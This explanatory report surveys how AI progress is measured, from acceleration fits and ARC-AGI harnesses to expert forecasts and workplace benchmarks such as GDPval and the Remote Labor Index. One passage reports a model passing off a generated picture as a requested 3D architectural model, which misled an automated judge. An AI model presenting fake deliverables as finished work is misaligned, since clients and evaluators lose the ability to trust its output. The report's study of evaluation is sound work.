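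### Whether progress has sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to its index, METR's horizons and two other measures. It fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well the curve predicted results from the following months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the main index, the horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

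Epoch AI does not attribute this to reasoning alone, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months. The growth rate is also uncertain, because several other curves fitted each measure nearly as well.

The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which progress had followed a single straight line. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained them for these conditions, which would fit the view that progress speeds up mostly where developers direct their training. But only about a year of results came from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

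METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, comparing recent models on Anthropic's own index with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the result depends on which models are counted. With only public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single leap and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including the latest unreleased models makes that argument hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9. Outsiders who track only public releases could therefore miss a speed-up for months.

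A more basic objection is that "twice as fast" only makes sense on a scale with equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares capability with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI guarantees that one more point is always the same improvement. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse.

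The formula for the common scale does not settle whether progress is steady or exponential. A statistician could replace each ability θ with e^θ, do the same with the difficulties and rewrite the formula to match. The new formula would predict exactly the same test results, but steady progress on the old scale would become exponential growth on the new one. Epoch AI's straight lines are a sensible convention, and a sudden change of pace on several measures at once is still worth explaining. But the lines don't show that AI became "twice as intelligent" in a given year, or that it will keep improving at a fixed rate.

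Since METR's tasks became too easy, forecasters have started to convert scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons. Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) compares these conversions with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI at work inside the companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

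Naam concludes that the charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. The comparison shows that an hour on one set of tasks is not equivalent to an hour on another, and that a conversion made for tidy software problems can be wrong by a factor of more than thirty elsewhere. It does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, since work inside a company is messier and some of it may be impossible for anyone. The index has a similar limit. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped it in November 2026, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

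### Profiles of ten abilities

A single line, whether in hours or in index points, cannot show which abilities are improving. Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (2025), on which Khoja and Hiscott based their list of barriers, keeps the abilities apart before adding them up. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and borrows its categories from research on human intelligence tests. They are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and the total is

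AGI score = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, a gain of about one point a month. At that rate, the score would reach 95% in autumn 2028, close to the date by which Khoja gave a 50% chance of that happening.

The scores for individual abilities give good reason to distrust that line. Most of the gain came from a few abilities. On-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points, hearing from 0 to 6, and mathematics from 4 to 10, the maximum, so mathematics could not raise the total any further. Three abilities did not improve. Storing memories stayed at 0, retrieving them at 4 and speed at 3. Those three accounted for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. If they had stayed where they were, the total could not have passed 77%, even with full marks for every other ability.

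Weighting the ten abilities equally is another convention. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would score 52%, and if mathematics counted double, it would score 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, which is reasonable for a definition of general intelligence. But employers don't value the abilities equally. A shop owner, for example, might not care about a system's hearing but care a lot about whether it remembers last month's instructions.

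Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten faculties, though not the same ones. They are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. The more important difference is the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system reaches the level of a well-educated adult, whereas Burnell and colleagues would place it within the whole range of adult performance in each faculty. A system might then be above 99% of adults in reasoning, 60% in attention and 10% in learning. This is the only one of these measures in which every number is a comparison with people, so it would show directly which gaps are closing. Testing a representative sample of adults on every task is expensive, however, and the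 framework is still a plan that has not yet produced a series of scores from which to draw a trend.

Using percentiles would also distort the trend. If scores follow a bell curve, going from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from the 90th to the 99th takes more than one standard deviation. A system that improved steadily would appear to improve quickly as it passed the average person and then slow down near the top. Once it beat everyone in the sample, it would stay at 100%, however much better it became.

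## What became of earlier lists of things AI could not do

People keep revising the list of tasks AI cannot do, so a fair way to tell whether it is shrinking is to check what has happened to each entry on lists fixed in advance.

### Thirty-nine tasks with forecast dates

One such list comes from the survey behind the 2047 forecast for machines that outperform people at every task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 about when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous problem in mathematics. Each researcher got only four of the tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

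The researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do most of the tasks within ten years. Grace and colleagues list six exceptions, which are the best test because the researchers expected them to take AI the longest. Each date below is 2023 plus the forecast number of years.

| Task | Even odds by | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explore a virtual world and write down the equations that govern it | 2035 | Disputed |
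| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 | Disputed |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not done |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference | 2042 | Disputed |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Disputed |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Done |

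AI completed the task that researchers expected to take it the longest, about 24 years ahead of their forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited the model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks open since the 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems that Grace and colleagues gave as examples, has also been proved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge produced the proof working with Claude. That proof alone might not count as completing the task, because the survey required a solution without further human input.

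The survey's theorem-proving task required AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, but people had posed the open problems that AI solved in 2026.

Two systems from 2026 each do about half of the virtual-world task. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a model explores an unfamiliar game, writes the game's rules as a computer program and tests the program against what happens. The model experiments for itself but does not produce equations. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that rediscovers real differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements, but does not choose the experiments.

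AI is probably closer to replicating a study than to producing an original one. Models already complete days-long software tasks for METR, and replicating a study is mostly that kind of work. An original study also needs a good design, and the models' designs for new AI tests were no use to METR. Wiring a house needs a robot that can work in a building it has never seen, and nothing AI has done in mathematics helps with that.

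### Which tasks fell early and which fell late

Thirty-two of the 39 tasks had been on the list since the first survey of the series, in 2016, so some of the early forecasts can now be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the researchers surveyed expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026 and a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in about 2022. Chatbots could write such essays by 2023, but researchers surveyed that year still thought robots could not yet fold laundry that well.

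Grace and colleagues also asked some researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answers, with 91 responses. AI has since advanced fastest in those subjects. The researchers may have known the difficulties of their own field best, or they may have judged how hard it would be for machines by how hard it is for people. Either way, experts in 2023 were poor at predicting the order in which AI would become able to do tasks, even when they were right that it would soon be able to do many of them.

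The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the researchers gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's a wait of 34. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. An error of 24 years on one task is less surprising given that rewording a question can move the forecast by about 70 years.

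The list is hard to score partly because Grace and colleagues asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A task could be feasible without anybody having done it, so the lack of a demonstration does not prove that it is infeasible. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked instead when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". That is much easier to check, though it misses anything a company keeps secret.

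Other entries have conditions that are easy to overlook. AI has beaten the best Go players since 2016, but the entry on Go allows the system to train on only as many games as a top player has played. Grace and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo, which won in 2016, played about a hundred million games against itself, while its opponent, Lee Sedol, had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The entry tests how quickly a system learns, so a developer who only wants to win has little reason to attempt it.

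Two people can score the same list differently because so much is left to interpretation. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* checks the near-term forecasts from the first survey and calls its verdicts somewhat subjective. The author later changed two verdicts, on playing the game StarCraft and on explaining a program's moves, which made the experts' forecasts look slightly worse.

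### Marcus's five tasks and the ten-task bet

In 2022, Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AGI, replied in an open letter with a shorter list of five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. He offered to bet Musk $100,000, and Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five.

In December 2024 Marcus made another bet, with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, four of them from the earlier list. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice.

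Neither deadline has arrived. On the evidence of late 2026, an outside judge might score the tasks like this:

| Task | List | Late 2026 | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Both | Disputed | How many mistakes the judges allow |
| Do the same for a new novel | Both | Disputed | How many mistakes the judges allow |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Both | Disputed | Whether small faults count |
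| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Both | Disputed | How many proofs stand for "any" |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2022 | Not done | A robot |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | 2024 | Done for simple games | Which games count |
| Write short biographies without making things up | 2024 | Disputed | How many mistakes the judges allow |
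| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 | Disputed | How many mistakes the judges allow |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | 2024 | Disputed | Taste |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | 2024 | Disputed | Taste |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help | 2024 | Disputed | Whether mathematics counts, and how much people helped |

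The code task shows why so many verdicts are unsettled. Cotra noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a programmer weeks or months. They had done so "not perfectly", but better than most people expected. People who think the task is about building large programs will say that AI has done it, while those who take "bug-free" literally will say that it has not, though few human programmers would meet that standard either.

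Marcus chose mostly ordinary human accomplishments and described them informally, which makes his list easy to care about but hard to score. The survey's mathematics task is easier to score, since a conjecture is either proved or not.

### ARC-AGI and Chollet's criterion

The ARC-AGI tests are sets of puzzles that their makers revise whenever AI solves them. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the player has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to colour in every closed shape. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old ones does not help much. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows.

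People found the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, got about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. Over the next few years, scores hardly improved even as models were trained on more and more text. Scores on the first version rose sharply only in late 2024, with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

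In December 2024, while discussing o3's results, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this criterion, trying to replace a solved test with a new one is a fair way to check for AGI, because AGI has not arrived as long as people can still devise such tasks.

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. A year after the second version came out, The Decoder described both versions as effectively saturated. Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, whose entries have to run offline, four teams passed 85% on the second version, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

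Part of this progress came from practice on the format. Because a computer can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper on the third version, offers some evidence that this or something like it happened. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta without being told which number stood for which colour.

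Modest programs can also solve a fair share of the puzzles. A model with 76 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Case and Danger's program, which has no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Neither seems likely to have much general intelligence. People use general abilities to solve these puzzles, but, as with chess, programs can use simpler methods.

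### The rules of ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. Each game adds complications from level to level. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowing that green usually means "go" doesn't help.

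The score depends on how few moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI system takes *a* moves, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a maximum of 115%. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the testers stop the system after five times the human number of moves, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level has five times the weight of the first, and a player who finishes only the first three can get at most 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

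The formula makes the results easy to misread. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Since every finished level earns at least 4%, the model finished at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight. But a score of 62.7% could come from a model that finished every level with 26% more moves than the baseline (1 / √0.627 ≈ 1.26), and a person who did the same would not seem to lack general intelligence.

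The formula counts only moves, so a system can think for any length of time, run programs and try out plans in its notes between moves without penalty.

### How easy the games are for people

ARC Prize, which makes ARC-AGI-3, describes it as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Across the public games, which are easier than the private ones, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

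The "human" score of 100% represents an imaginary player who finishes every level of every game, using no more moves on each level than the median player who finished it. This is closer to the combined performance of a group than to that of any one person, so a typical person would score well below 100%.

The tasks described as "easy for people" have also taken people longer with each version. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people needed about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first version and about five minutes in the second. In the third, a successful attempt at a game took about eight minutes. These times aren't a fair comparison of difficulty, since a game has several levels, but the makers have had to look further each time to find something AI could not do.

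### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

ARC-AGI-3 stayed hard for AI for less than half a year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports two very different scores for the model on the same private games, depending on the harness. The later figures below are Faisal's, from ARC Prize's report of 4 December.

| Result | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
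|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It tended to turn each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position.

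Astra cost more than fifteen times as much per game as the human players, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $130 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, which comes to less than $20 a game. Chollet and ARC Prize define AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. On these games, Astra met that standard in moves but not in dollars. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast, though.

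### What the harness adds

The harness matters so much because it determines what the model can remember. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's experiment, explains that in July the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

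OpenAI changed both with a harness that kept the reasoning and condensed the record when it became too long, instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had finished it.

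Zeng and colleagues' harness, which has the model write the rules as a program, raised Sol's score on the same public games to 95.35%. Sol therefore scored 13%, 38% or 95%, depending on the software around it. The last figure is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues replayed games with scores under 80 and kept the better result.

ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of such harnesses, because a designer who knows the games can build the solution into the software, and the score then reflects the designer's intelligence. In the extreme case, a harness that ARC Prize itself released scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. Harnesses can also work unevenly. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game, which only two of 14 people had finished.

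But keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hint about any game, so it is not help of this kind. ARC Prize's statement that people and AI systems received identical information is true of the instructions, but the people could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A person who lost every thought after each move would probably do badly too. The score with the reasoning kept is therefore a better measure of what the system can do, while the standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

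Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasizes the harness, which did account for the 37 points between Astra's two scores. But GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning kept in the same way, scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. Most of the gap between that score and Astra's 99.9% on the private games must have come from a better model.

The contest entries support the same conclusion, since their makers have to use models small enough to run on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in nine hours, using a single graphics card and a model that anyone can download. The agent tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and records in files which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes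 the result to a combination of many design and training choices rather than to any single one.

### A fourth version

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, describes each version as a response to weaknesses that progress on the previous one exposed. The first version lasted about five years, the second about one, and the third less than six months, if we count the harness that keeps the model's reasoning. No one has yet claimed the $700,000 prize for solving the third version within the contest's limits, so small offline systems still fall short.

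ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It is meant to test an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Case and Danger also call it a test of open-ended innovation.

Testing invention would be a considerable change, because Chollet's criterion is about tasks that are easy for ordinary people, and inventing something new is not obviously one of them. If ordinary people do well on ARC-AGI-4 and AI does badly, there will still be a gap by his criterion. If most people do badly too, a low AI score would be interesting, but it would not be evidence of the kind of gap that the first three versions measured. The human results therefore deserve at least as much attention as the first AI scores.

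Even if nobody could write a new test of this kind, AI might still be worse than people at important things, because the criterion leaves out every task that ordinary people find hard, such as surgery. One clear example is enough to show that the criterion has not been met, but a failed search would show only that the people who tried could not think of such a task.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was a different kind of list because its questions are hard for people too. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected questions from specialists in many fields and kept those that the leading models of the time got wrong. In the paper that introduced the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

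The two scores are not quite comparable, because the later model could use tools. Some answers in the key are also probably wrong, so nobody knows the highest score that correct answers could earn. Still, tools and errors can't easily explain a rise from 8% to 74% in under two years.

Models were bound to score low at first, because the makers had thrown out the questions that models could answer. Some questions probably survived because a model happened to answer them wrong, and the same model might have got them right on another try. Later models would therefore have scored a little higher even if AI had not improved.

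### How the choice of entries affects the result

Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI both selected questions that AI could not answer at the time, so their first scores don't show how much AI could do. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks in the world, AI can do all but ten, and somebody makes a test out of those ten. AI scores 0%. A year later, a new model can do nine of them and scores 90%, but across all the tasks, AI has gone from 99% to 99.9%. The scores would have been the same if AI had started out unable to do 500 tasks and the test had contained ten of those. In that case, the other 490 might be as far out of reach as before.

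The survey and Marcus's lists avoid part of this problem, since nobody replaced the entries after the fact. But they too include only tasks that somebody thought worth asking about, usually ones at the edge of what AI could do. People rarely ask about tasks AI can already do, such as adding two numbers, or tasks that seem far beyond it, as proving the Riemann hypothesis did in 2016.

People also choose entries that they can check. The survey turns "write a good novel" into "write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list", because a judge can look up the list. This is sensible, but if Karpathy is right that reinforcement learning works best where a program can mark the answers, AI also learns the easiest entries to score first. The scores above fit this pattern. The clearest successes are in mathematics and in games with a definite way to win, and most of the disputes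 are over words such as "reliably" or "Pulitzer-caliber". A list of checkable tasks will therefore tend to shrink faster than a list of everything people do.

The most serious gap in these lists is the failures that nobody thought to include. None of the survey's 39 tasks requires a system to keep learning in the same job for months, yet two years later Khoja and Hiscott reviewed the barriers to AGI and thought this was the only one that would need a breakthrough. AI could have completed all 39 tasks without anyone learning whether it could do this. In 2023, nobody would have thought to ask whether a model that could solve open problems in mathematics would advise someone who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

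A less biased list would start from tasks that people already do, recorded by someone who was not thinking about AI. Researchers could draw a random sample from it and set the standard for each task before testing the models. The list would contain many dull tasks that AI mastered long ago and some that no critic had thought of. The share of tasks that AI could do would mean more than its score on any of the lists above.

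## Whether success on tests carries over to paid work

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have run the broadest test so far of AI on ordinary work. They used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor list that describes 18,786 tasks from nearly every occupation. The department did not choose the tasks to show what AI can or cannot do. Four smaller studies test AI on the kind of work that professionals deliver, or on the daily work of AI organisations. The latest success rates range from zero to about three-quarters, mainly because the judges used different standards and AI had to produce different kinds of work.

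### Thousands of ordinary tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) kept the 63% of O\*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn these tasks into specific assignments of about 150 words, each containing all the information a worker would need. They gave each assignment to five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words.

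The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that the assignment was realistic, then rated the five answers from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of them. They did not know that AI had written the answers. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without changes, though it was only just good enough. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of their initial data, for example because judges had failed attention checks or rated everything alike. The final set has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 assignments from 6,648 tasks.

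Of all the answers, 60% scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal work had the lowest pass rate, at 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0%, though only for the parts of those jobs that involve writing. A range of 19 points across 22 occupational groups is narrow for a technology known for uneven abilities. But each group contains many tasks, and its average can hide poor results on some of them, as Gans describes.

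### Waves and tides

Mertens and colleagues asked whether AI takes over work in "crashing waves" or as a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, a model can do nearly all tasks up to a certain length and almost none beyond it. Each improvement moves the boundary, so workers whose tasks lie just beyond it see AI go quickly from useless to competent. In a rising tide, success depends only slightly on length, and a better model does somewhat better at tasks of every length.

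To find out, they fitted the kind of curve that METR uses for its time horizons. If *p* is the chance that an answer gets at least a 7 and *T* is the number of minutes the task takes a person, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ *T*

The curve fitted to the MIT data gives a success rate of 63% on one-hour tasks and 57% on ten-hour tasks. Its slope is −0.27, whereas the same curve fitted to METR's data has a slope of −1.08. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length, the MIT slope implies 53% on tasks ten times as long, while METR's implies 34%. The MIT data therefore suggest that AI is improving across tasks of many lengths at once. Newer models also improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones.

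Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to over 70%. Across tasks of all lengths, the gain was between 7.9 and 10 percentage points a year. If this continues, AI will succeed at most of these tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, or 78–91% of the time if the answer must be better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues consider these projections an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have.

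Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimates. This sounds more dramatic than it is because the curve of success against task length is so flat. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a model that gets two points better can do tasks twice as long at the same success rate. They prefer the yearly gain for this reason. The flat curve can also make AI look weak, since it implies that the best models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

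### Why the MIT curve is so flat

The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for their disagreement with METR. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones hardly changed METR's slope. Judges may have been wrong about how long the tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

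Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason is the nature of the work. METR's tasks are mostly ones with a definite right answer, such as finding a subtle bug. A single mistake can ruin a long program, whereas a memo with one weak paragraph may still be usable. But computing and mathematical occupations don't stand out in the MIT data, as they should if software work naturally had a steep slope. Their slope was −0.29, close to the average.

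The form of the assignments may matter more than their subject. Much of a two-day job is usually spent finding the right files, trying something that fails and starting again. An assignment that supplies all the information and asks for a short written answer removes most of that work, even if a judge honestly estimates that such a job takes two days. The judges also only read the answers, so they could easily have missed a fault that would stop a program from running.

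### What a test of written answers leaves out

The MIT study deliberately leaves out work that requires opening and editing files or going back and forth with colleagues and customers. GPT-4's screening also removed 37% of the O\*NET tasks, including mainly physical ones.

For physical work, robots matter more than language models. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), existing robots can do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours. But robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings, such as a well-organised warehouse, and can do little of a nurse's or a general repairer's work even under tightly controlled conditions. They can compete with people on cost for just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

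The MIT study includes tasks like writing a plumber's quotation but not tasks like fitting the pipe, so the forecast of 88–97% by 2030 doesn't apply to the whole economy.

### GDPval: comparing AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on the kinds of work office workers produce, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 well-paid occupations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and some take weeks. According to Epoch AI, another expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional.

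In the 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In updated results from 2026, the top model won or tied about 74%.

Counting ties makes the models look slightly better in these figures. If two equally good bookkeepers each prepare 100 reports and the judges call 20 pairs a tie, each bookkeeper wins 40 comparisons and ties 20, for a score of 60%. A model that scores 50% is therefore still a little behind. But the model that scored 74% lost only about a quarter of its comparisons, so it was ahead of the professionals unless nearly half of all comparisons were ties.

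In *GDPval*, Patwardhan (2026) found that models did better when they got more context about a task, reasoned for longer or had better software around them. The benefit of context is a reason to expect models to do worse in an ordinary office, where nobody has written everything down. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

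### The Remote Labor Index: finished freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours, an average of more than 25 hours each. The projects came from 358 freelancers and cost $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI system's files with the freelancer's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

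When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%, or six projects. By summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or 99 projects. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Some of the early rise came from a better harness rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the harness used for the summer results. It let the models operate a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and gave them up to 24 hours for each project. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. This was a reasonable change, since a freelancer also has a computer and time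 to revise.

Success on the index held steady or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. This supports the flat curve in the MIT study, because these projects needed complete files and had no 700-word limit. Outside software, the length of a job seems to be a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

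The summer results also show why people still have to do the judging. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch a fake like this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI agents are still weak at operating the software needed to do that. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.25%.

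### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a checklist of what Epoch AI would require from an employee, and Epoch AI would hand the task over only to a model that met every item.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average for tasks from Epoch AI's work. They warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating that work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Fable 5.1, for example, had plenty of samples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to make its point. Epoch AI would have rejected the models' work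 or sent it back for revision on every task.

In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models worked at a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

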